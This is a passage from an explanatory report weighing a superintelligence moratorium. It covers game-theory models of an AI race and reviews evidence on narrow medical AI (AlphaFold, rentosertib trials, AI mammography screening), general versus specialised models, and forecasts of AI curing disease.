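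A real moratorium would preserve something like the present world, so its appeal depends on how much governments value that world. Suppose a country that broke the moratorium would certainly win, again with a 15% chance of catastrophe. If its leaders value the present halfway between a safe defeat and a safe win (0.5), they should keep the moratorium once C reaches 2.33, compared with 1.59 in the original example. If narrow medical tools raised the value of life under the moratorium to 0.7, the threshold would fall to 1. Medicine helps more directly here, because the country would give up less by going without superintelligence. But this works only if superintelligence wouldn't soon provide much better medicine.

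The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those answers concern advanced AI in general, and don't measure how much danger a race adds compared with a pause. Because a country that takes more risk in the model also gains more speed, a higher risk figure makes a joint pause easier to sustain but makes pausing alone much harder to justify. With equal rivals, raising the risk from 5% to 30% lowers the threshold for a joint pause from 2.93 to 0.58 and raises the threshold for pausing alone from 5.16 to about 21.

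Uncertainty has an even larger effect than sharing the prize. If σ, the measure of uncertainty, doubles to 0.2, the thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners helps a country less when the outcome depends more on luck. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their equations one country always wins, so the model leaves out the possibility that no one succeeds.

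Governments also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing. They cite a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the safety institutes that governments set up soon afterwards. This is good evidence that officials have heard the warnings, but weaker evidence that they would give up a military advantage in response. Trump was still dismissing the warnings in September 2026. Even a worried president has to think about the next election, which the model leaves out by treating each country as a single decision-maker.

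Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe won't stop a race that has already begun. Suppose AGI is worth 1 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, and there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 10. Ignoring development costs, a country that deploys first can expect −0.65, and one that waits for its rival to deploy −1.5. If each side would lose 100 instead, the figures are −14.15 and −15. Deploying first is better by 0.85 in both cases, because each side suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it.

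This conclusion assumes that the rival will go ahead with the same level of risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of winning safely. Pausing also lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and if the catastrophe would be bad enough, that reduction is worth more than a better chance of winning. In Tan's model, waiting doesn't reduce the risk. He is right that restraint is pointless if it doesn't change what the rival does or how safely, but an agreement is meant to change that.

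Tan also describes how countries can end up racing because each thinks it is more careful than its rival. If the US government expects a 15% risk of catastrophe from its own AGI and a 30% risk from China's, and rates the harm of a catastrophe at 10, then going first lowers the expected harm by 1.5. The worse the catastrophe, the stronger this extra reason to go first. If China's government believes the reverse, both will race for the sake of safety. One of Tan's remedies is to give the country that comes second half of the prize, so that neither would gain by coming first.

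The models by Roussel and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues give each side only one decision, whereas real countries can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change their speed at any time, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of it. If the risk of disaster is low, the companies race. If it is high, steady racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety research is. If the risk is intermediate, both outcomes are stable, and when the companies do hold back, each does so because it expects the other to race if it doesn't.

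Faster safety research makes this restraint easier to sustain. In the simplest case, the risk per unit of time is constant once a company gets ahead of safety research. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, they can sustain restraint when the risk is at least 0.5. If it moves at 90% of top speed, a risk of 0.1 is enough, because racing is then only slightly faster than keeping pace with safety research.

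Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and in the middle range of risk a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what the others do, so news of a close rival only gives them a reason to take more risk. Countries with an agreement could use the same news to catch cheating early, and each would have less reason to cheat if it expected the other to find out.

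## What have narrow medical tools achieved?

Narrow AI tools have transformed the study of protein shapes and helped radiologists find more breast cancers. But as of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). This record helps in estimating how much a country would give up by not building superintelligence.

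### What AlphaFold can and can't predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape helps determine what it does. Laboratories can spend months or years working out a single structure. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 showed that software could often come close to laboratory accuracy. It did so in CASP, a competition in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

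AlphaFold starts by searching databases for similar proteins, mostly from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to compensate for a change in the other. AlphaFold combines these clues with patterns it learned from known structures. It estimates how each pair of amino acids relates, places the whole chain in three dimensions, and feeds the result back in to refine it.

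AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score, so researchers can judge which parts of a prediction to trust. In 2021, DeepMind found that the program made confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids in human proteins. Laboratory structures covered only 17%. Many of the amino acids without confident predictions are in flexible regions that have no fixed shape to predict.

AlphaFold's free predictions of protein structures can be useful in the search for drugs. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Lyu and colleagues used its structures of two receptors to search large libraries for compounds that would bind to them, then tested hundreds of these compounds in the laboratory. For these receptors, about as many compounds bound as when the team started from structures measured in costly experiments.

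A drug developer needs to know much more than a protein's shape. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how a small molecule might fit into a protein, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) calls this "only half the battle" in choosing which molecules to make. Isomorphic Labs' newer software also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. In February 2026, the company announced that the software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how molecules fit into proteins.

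Even a molecule that binds perfectly to its target protein may break down before it reaches the right tissue, or damage the liver. It may also do nothing for the patient because the protein was not causing the disease. Researchers still have to test for these problems in animals and people.

### Rentosertib

The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for a drug and to design the molecule. The drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, according to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The two standard drugs slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it.

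Insilico's software searched biological data and the text of scientific papers and grants for proteins involved in fibrosis, and ranked one called TNIK first. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, but nobody had tested a drug against it in patients with fibrosis. Other software then generated molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested some of them. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) reports that going from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate took about 18 months. A Phase 1 trial, which mainly tests safety, then enrolled 78 healthy people, and the drug was tolerated well enough for Insilico to try it in patients.

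The next trial, Phase 2a, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The table shows how many patients had adverse events, health problems that arose during treatment, whether or not the drug caused them. The figures come from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025).

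| Treatment | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 patients |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 patients |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 patients |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 patients |

The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. This is encouraging for a disease in which lung capacity normally declines. But the 95% confidence intervals were wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these figures puts the drug's advantage between about −10 and 250 ml, so the trial does not rule out that the drug had no effect.

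The safety results are also less clear than Insilico suggests. Its announcement describes serious adverse events as rare, but 39% of patients on the most promising dose had one, compared with 18% on the placebo. The groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance, but liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons patients stopped treatment. A larger trial will have to show whether people can take the drug for years.

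That trial has now begun. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had dosed the first patient in Phase 3, the large trial regulators usually rely on when deciding whether to approve a drug. Proffitt reports that the company plans to compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, which should give a much better estimate of both benefit and harm.

Insilico calls its Phase 3 trial the world's first of a drug driven by generative AI. The claim depends on what counts as such a drug. Generate:Biomedicines, an American company, had started a Phase 3 trial of its AI-engineered antibody for severe asthma in December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

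### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

AI-discovered drugs have done unusually well in Phase 1 trials and about as well as other drugs in Phase 2. The best-known figures come from a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis. By the end of 2023, 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed Phase 1 and 21 of them (88%) had succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%, according to the review *Redefining drug discovery*. In Phase 2, where the sample was smaller, about 40% succeeded, which is normal for the industry.

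More recent figures show the same pattern. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, compared AI-enabled drugs at small biotechnology companies with other drugs at similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in Phase 1 (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). They did no better than the others in Phase 2, and too few had finished Phase 3 to compare. The sample was small, and industry-wide success rates had not changed from the year before.

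One explanation for the difference is that Phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how the body absorbs and removes it, while Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether acting on the target helps patients. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, AI seems to be good at producing well-behaved molecules but has not yet made it easier to know which targets matter.

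Even the Phase 1 advantage may be partly due to the choice of projects. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites critics who point out that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's account is consistent with this. Developers of most AI-enabled drugs in the IQVIA comparison used AI to design the molecule, typically for a known target, and fewer used it to find the target. Rentosertib is a more informative test of AI than most of these drugs because its success depends on a target that software picked.

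The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, found that of the drugs that entered each stage between 2011 and 2020, about 52% passed Phase 1, 29% Phase 2, 58% Phase 3 and 91% regulatory review. Multiplying these rates gives 7.9%, so about one drug in 13 that entered trials reached patients. Raising only the Phase 1 rate to 75% would lift the total to 11.4%, or about one in nine, while doubling the Phase 2 rate instead would lift it to 15.8%.

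There have also been clear failures, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that sells AI services to drug companies, lists several. DSP-1181, often described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, began Phase 1 in 2020, and its developers dropped it two years later. An eczema cream from the British company BenevolentAI was safe in Phase 2a but did not reduce itching or inflammation enough. Schrödinger, an American company, stopped developing a cancer drug in 2025 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment. These cases show that a promising design can still fail for ordinary reasons. They don't show that AI made the drugs worse, since most new drugs fail.

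Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of the work on AlphaFold, has yet to start a clinical trial. Hassabis first expected AI-designed drugs to be in trials by the end of 2025, and the company later set a target of the end of 2026. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on November 17, he still described its first drugs as moving "towards clinical trials". The company reported good preclinical results, from before any tests in people, in cancer and immune diseases.

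The new funding also changes the comparison with general AI companies. Isomorphic has now raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, almost 13 times what it had raised by March 2025, so investors will invest heavily in medical AI before it has produced a drug. However, Isomorphic combines its specialised models with AI agents that reason about biology, so it is no longer purely a narrow AI company.

### Why faster discovery saves so little time

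AI mostly speeds up the early part of drug development, which is a small part of the whole process. The table shows rentosertib's timeline from the discovery of its target to the date when Insilico hopes for approval. Dates after September 2026 are the company's plans, and the date for choosing the candidate is estimated from the 18 months that Ren and colleagues report.

| Step | Dates | Months | What sets the pace |
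|---|---|---|---|
| From target to drug candidate | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 | AI, chemistry and laboratory tests |
| Further safety studies and Phase 1 | Mid-2021 to June 2023 | 24 | Toxicity tests and volunteers |
| Phase 2a | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 | Recruitment and 12 weeks of treatment |
| Analysis and preparation for Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 | Analysis, regulators and planning |
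| Phase 3 recruitment | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | Finding eligible patients |
| Last patients' treatment and first results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 | A year of treatment |
| Application and review | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 | Paperwork and regulators |

The whole process would take 129 months, or almost 11 years, so Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster discovery here too. Halving the time Insilico took to find its candidate would have saved nine months, or 7% of the total. If the software had produced the molecule instantly, the saving would have been 14%.

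Insilico states that this early work usually takes two and a half to four years. On that basis, AI saved 12 to 30 months on rentosertib, which would have shortened the whole path by 9% to 19%. That is valuable, but hardly revolutionary for patients. Someone who already had pulmonary fibrosis when the software picked TNIK in 2019 is unlikely to live until 2030.

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI can greatly speed up the work before clinical trials. "But after that," he said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Roland reports that across the industry, the full development path in 2025 was as long as at any time in the past decade, because trials took longer, partly due to slow recruitment, and companies left longer gaps between them.

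Some of this time is easier to cut than the rest. Proffitt reports that Insilico expects to need about 50 sites for its Phase 3 trial. If all were open throughout recruitment, each would enrol about one patient every four months. Doubling the number of sites could in principle save 13 months, which is more than would be saved by halving the discovery time. AI could also help hospitals find eligible patients in their records, or companies prepare their applications to regulators. These changes depend at least as much on money and organisation as on new science.

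The year of treatment is harder to shorten because the disease progresses slowly and researchers must wait to see whether the drug changes its course. They could get around this by finding a substance in the blood that responds sooner. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that levels of a protein involved in making collagen fell in patients who took rentosertib, and that the fall tended to go with better lung capacity. Regulators might accept shorter trials if larger studies confirmed that such a marker predicts how patients fare. Those studies would have to include long trials, because a drug can improve a blood test without helping people live longer.

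Weather forecasting shows how quickly people can establish that a narrow AI works when results don't take years. Google DeepMind trained a model on decades of global weather records and data on nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the US government's main global model, according to a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. Forecasters could check each prediction within the week, and errors during testing harmed nobody, whereas drug developers must wait years for results and their trials can harm participants.

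Faster discovery might matter more than these figures suggest. A company that can design a molecule in a year at low cost can try more targets and lose less when one fails. But ProMarket, a publication on economics and competition, points out that trials and the failures in them account for most of the roughly $2.6 billion it takes to bring a drug to market. Sending more candidates into trials would therefore be expensive unless AI also got better at predicting which would work.

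### What AI did for breast screening

Medical tools that read images can reach patients sooner because they fit into work that hospitals already do. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The trial assigned almost 106,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

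Earlier results showed that radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, while the screening found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, who then has unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These are often aggressive, and an effective screening programme should have few of them.

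| Result | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed that AI-supported breast cancer screening did not lead to many more interval cancers than screening without AI, and that it saved a great deal of work. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) both present the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the trial doesn't establish a reduction. Its statistics are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18%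 increase. This narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more.

The trial leaves some doubt about how much the extra detection helps. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the others might have turned up at a later screening or caused illness years afterwards, so finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity with AI doesn't settle this, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89, which is a hopeful sign, but the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

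The saving in labour is already a good reason to use the software where radiologists are scarce, and several Swedish regions have begun to do so. But MASAI tested only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced, so other programmes will need to check their own results. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the software reduced the workload but left the decision to radiologists, much as supporters of tool AI would want.

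### Tools that disappoint, and tools that weaken skills

Other narrow tools have reached hospitals with much less evidence behind them. Hundreds of American hospitals had access to a program from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on more than 27,000 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts, many of them false, for 18% of all hospital stays.

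A tool that works well can cause a different problem if doctors come to depend on it. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied this at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

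The drop is worrying because the 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They may have got used to waiting for the software to point things out. But this wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Hospitals could have doctors do some examinations without AI and track how they perform, because keeping a person in charge protects patients only if that person can still do the job.

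### Are data and incentives the real limits?

Emilia Javorsky, a doctor and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, thinks people who promise that superintelligence will cure cancer misunderstand what is holding medicine back. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she blames poor data, the complexity of biology and badly designed incentives more than a shortage of intelligence. Javorsky lost her father to cancer more than a decade ago, and she told the Center for Humane Technology in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* that she went back through the medical literature to see how much had changed since. Cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year.

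Her argument about data rests on the premise that AI can either work out answers from known principles, as a chess program does from the rules, or learn them from examples. AlphaFold had a large collection of measured structures and a clear definition of a correct answer. Cancer researchers have no complete set of rules for how a cell behaves and no comparable collection of data on how tumours respond to treatment, and even a more capable system couldn't learn from measurements nobody has made. A tumour also changes as it grows, so a drug that kills most of its cells can leave resistant ones to spread.

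Incentives make the missing knowledge harder to get. A company has little reason to pay for a trial of an old drug that its competitors can also sell, and a hospital gains little by sharing records with its rivals. Javorsky describes American health care as a coordination failure, in which everyone can see the system getting worse but nobody can fix it alone. She also sees an opportunity, because many drugs are about to lose patent protection, health care already takes 27% of federal spending, and a large majority of Americans want major changes to their institutions. She thinks AI could help by reducing friction and better aligning people's interests.

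The trial results support much of Javorsky's conclusion, although it also suits her employer's campaign against superintelligence. If AI improves Phase 1 results without improving Phase 2 results, then developers mainly lack an understanding of disease. Cancer drugs in general have even worse results. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that a cancer drug takes an average of 10.8 years to complete all three phases and has less than a 5% chance of succeeding.

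Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, agrees with much but not all of the essay. In *F Cancer*, he particularly welcomes its objection to the idea that technology alone can solve such problems. The essay's emphasis on institutions is also close to that of Kapoor and colleagues.

Drug-company leaders emphasise different stages of the process. Zhavoronkov's remark about traffic supports Javorsky's view of trials, but he has great hopes for the biology. He thinks TNIK could be involved in more than 60 conditions and might even be a target for slowing ageing, though he accepts that his company still has to run the experiments. Hassabis disagrees with Javorsky more directly. He founded Isomorphic on the belief that AI can model biology "at the most fundamental molecular level". Such models would make up for some of the missing data by predicting what researchers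 would otherwise have to measure.

If Javorsky is right that the main obstacles are data and incentives, they will also limit narrow AI, such as a cancer model trained only on biology. Governments would get more from narrow tools if they also paid for shared datasets, larger trial networks and studies of unpatented drugs. Hassabis's view implies that better models could overcome some of these obstacles by identifying better drug targets. If he is right, Isomorphic's drugs should fail less often in Phase 2, but the company has not yet begun Phase 1.

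## Does medical progress need general AI?

General AI already helps medical research, but there is little evidence that medicine needs superintelligence. People who say medicine needs general AI may mean that general models answer medical questions better than specialised ones, that general models help scientists make and use narrow tools, or that only superintelligence can cure the hardest diseases. A ban on superintelligence would harm patients most if the third claim were true.

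### Do general models give doctors better answers?

Two studies from June 2026 tested OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature, and reached opposite conclusions. The model's maker estimates that 40% of physicians use it.

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared OpenEvidence and another specialised tool with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). The general models did better on 500 questions from two standard tests. But AI models graded the answers, and peer reviewers objected that general models had seen the correct answers in training, which could bias the grading. The researchers then used 100 questions based on real questions from physicians. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models again did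 better.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the reverse. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence and asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers in their own specialties, also without knowing the source. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 25 percentage points higher than its share of losses. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21 points. However, OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only about 1% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the survey. OpenEvidence's margin also fell to 14 points on questions from a public test.

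Each study's questions may have favoured the tool that won. Feng and colleagues point out that Oermann's clinical questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT system, while their own came from OpenEvidence, and doctors may use the two for different things. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. Both results could therefore be right. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

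*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 questions written by physicians in China. All ten correctly answered at least 311 of the 319 questions about treatment guidelines, but they did much worse at applying the guidelines. In 852 cases the question was explicit, while in another 365 the system was given a laboratory report and had to find the problem itself. The table shows the share of available points that five of the systems earned.

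| System | Type | Cases with an explicit question | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | Medical | 0.658 | 0.374 |
| OpenEvidence | Medical | 0.363 | 0.447 |
| Kimi-K3 | General | 0.442 | 0.345 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | General | 0.453 | 0.252 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General | 0.448 | 0.213 |

A medical system came first on each task, but OpenEvidence, one of the two medical systems tested, came only seventh on the cases with an explicit question. Zhao and colleagues caution that two systems are too few to judge the class. On the laboratory reports, the ten systems were fairly good at picking out the relevant information (an average score of 0.77) but poor at naming the evidence that applied to the patient (0.17) and recommending what to do (0.16).

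Specialisation can also make up for size. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares 14 models on 3,076 medical questions. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, beat two larger general models, but the general model Qwen 3.7 Plus scored highest on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

These studies are weak evidence for narrow AI in the strict sense, because the specialised systems are language models too. MedGemma, for example, is a general model that Google trained further on medical data. The results suggest that adapting a model to medicine helps, but not that the general model was unnecessary.

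### Where narrow models still win

Language models remain much weaker than AlphaFold at working out protein structures. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) tested twelve general and specialised language models without other software. The strongest scored between 84.1 and 91.9 on questions about a protein's sequence, but no more than 67.9 on questions about its structure. None scored above 48.0 at identifying local shapes such as coils and strands.

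General models can do some technical work in biology. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports that such models performed well above chance at tasks such as finding a protein's functional regions, though their wrong answers were worded as confidently as their correct ones. The paper does not compare them with specialised tools.

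*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large general science model with Biology-Instruction, a language model specialised in biology. Both learned from the same biological information, although the general model's version was in more fluent prose. The general model scored 78.14 against Biology-Instruction's 2.57 on a test about protein fluorescence, and 72.70 against 19.79 at identifying what enzymes do. But the general model was also larger, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from generality and how much from size. The comparison also doesn't cover specialised programs that aren't language models, such as AlphaFold.

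Size may matter less for models trained only on biological data. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), larger protein models do not consistently predict the effects of mutations better than smaller ones. Human language has a shared grammar and a fairly stable vocabulary, whereas biological data vary from molecules to whole organisms and from one experiment to the next. Biologists may therefore gain more from new kinds of data, and models designed for that data, than from larger models.

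### What general models have added to biology

General models have helped biologists mainly by proposing ideas and running narrow tools. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked two Claude models to design new proteins that would stick to 16 chosen targets. Proteins that stick to a target are called binders, and they include most antibody drugs for cancer.

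People chose the targets, paid for the computing and wrote about 16,000 words of instructions. Claude then worked for 24 to 48 hours at a time without human help on any design decision. It read about each target, chose where the new protein should attach, installed the software and ranked 30 designs. But narrow open-source models generated the proteins' shapes and sequences, and others predicted whether they would bind.

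Two laboratories made and tested the proteins. One target gave no usable results. Of Claude's 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of those targets had at least one binder. For a protein called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition. That comparison somewhat favors Claude, because Anthropic had given it reports and results from past competitions.

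Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories, concluded that Claude matched or surpassed expert designers at using these tools, though it did not beat the best entry in a competition on the Nipah virus. Anthropic sells Claude and Adaptyv sells laboratory tests, so both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Adaptyv also stresses that binding is only the first step towards a drug.

*Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design*, an academic study of four leading agents on 76 protein-design tasks, found more limited abilities. The best agents beat software that followed fixed steps but did consistently worse than experts. The agents usually picked suitable tools, but they compared too few designs and stopped too soon. They improved substantially when the researchers made them evaluate designs more thoroughly. This may help explain Claude's better results,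 because about two-thirds of Anthropic's instructions were about managing the work, including how to check results and use the whole budget.

The same project shows how a general model can help improve a narrow tool. Before the main experiment, Anthropic used its Claude Science software to test ways of predicting which of 3,532 earlier designs had bound. A combination of three narrow models scored 0.66, where 1 means ranking every true binder above every failure. AlphaFold 3 had scored 0.55. Most of the gain came from a newer narrow model, which scored 0.62 by itself.

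Other systems propose hypotheses for scientists to test. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) is a set of agents based on the general model Gemini. Some agents suggest ideas, others criticise them, and another ranks them in a tournament of simulated debates. The system can search the web and biological databases, and some research partners are testing a version that can run AlphaFold.

In one test, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose five from its 30 highest-ranked proposals, and three of the five killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The result is promising, but experts helped choose the drugs, and many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

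Ghareeb and Chang (2025) describe Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin searched the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, and suggested treating the disease by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. It analysed laboratory results, revised its ideas and picked out ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for another purpose. People did the laboratory work, and nobody has yet shown that ripasudil helps patients with this disease. According to *Nature*'s press release on the two systems (2026), both teams designed their systems to work with scientists, not to replace them.

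All of these results come from models that already exist, so a ban on superintelligence need not rule them out, though a stricter law could. Claude, a capable and general model, designed binders for a day or two without supervision, and Tegmark's test is meant to exclude that combination. Laboratories could keep much of the benefit by having a scientist approve each stage, though the work would be somewhat slower.

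There is less evidence that general models speed up clinical trials, which take up most of the time in drug development. The models can help draft trial plans, but laboratory results don't show how much time that would save.

### Could AI cure most diseases in ten years?

Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He began his career as a biologist, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

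In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and predicted that they could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He argued that much past progress came from a few broadly useful inventions, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The same scientists often made several of these inventions, and some could have been made years earlier, so he thought a shortage of talented researchers had held progress back. He also expected clinical trials to become faster as AI developed more effective drugs, because trials are slow partly when a drug's effect is so small that researchers need many patients to detect it.

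Covid-19 vaccines support Amodei's point about trials, since the first ones went from design to emergency approval in less than a year. But researchers could see within months whether a vaccine worked because so many people were catching the virus, an advantage that drugs for slow diseases don't have. At rentosertib's pace, a drug whose target AI identified today would reach patients in late 2037, after Amodei's ten years are over. His forecast therefore depends on much shorter trials or on cures already in development.

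The chief executive of the drug company Novartis is more cautious, and expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to eight within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*. That would be a big improvement, but a drug started in 2036 would still not arrive until 2044.

AI's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how fast it will advance medicine. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that software can check a proposed mathematical solution at almost no cost, so AI can generate and test huge numbers of them. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. A more intelligent system might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for the results.

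The best early evidence for Amodei's forecast would be a clear rise in the share of AI-designed drugs that succeed in Phase 2. Another good sign would be an AI-led invention as widely useful as CRISPR. Flat Phase 2 results for drugs designed with 2026 models would count against the forecast. Today's flat results are weaker evidence, because the drugs now finishing Phase 2 were designed with much older AI. In the Stanford interview published by McDowell, Hassabis, who is also optimistic, said there should be 20 AlphaFolds by now and that the industry should "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer".

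Amodei argues that very capable AI would be enough to find cures. Even if he is right, that wouldn't show that superintelligence is necessary. Narrow tools and human scientists might find many of the same cures later, just as ordinary research produced drugs that cure most cases of hepatitis C. Nobody knows which diseases they would fail to cure, or whether a superintelligence would do better without data that no one has collected.

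### Bostrom's case against a long wait

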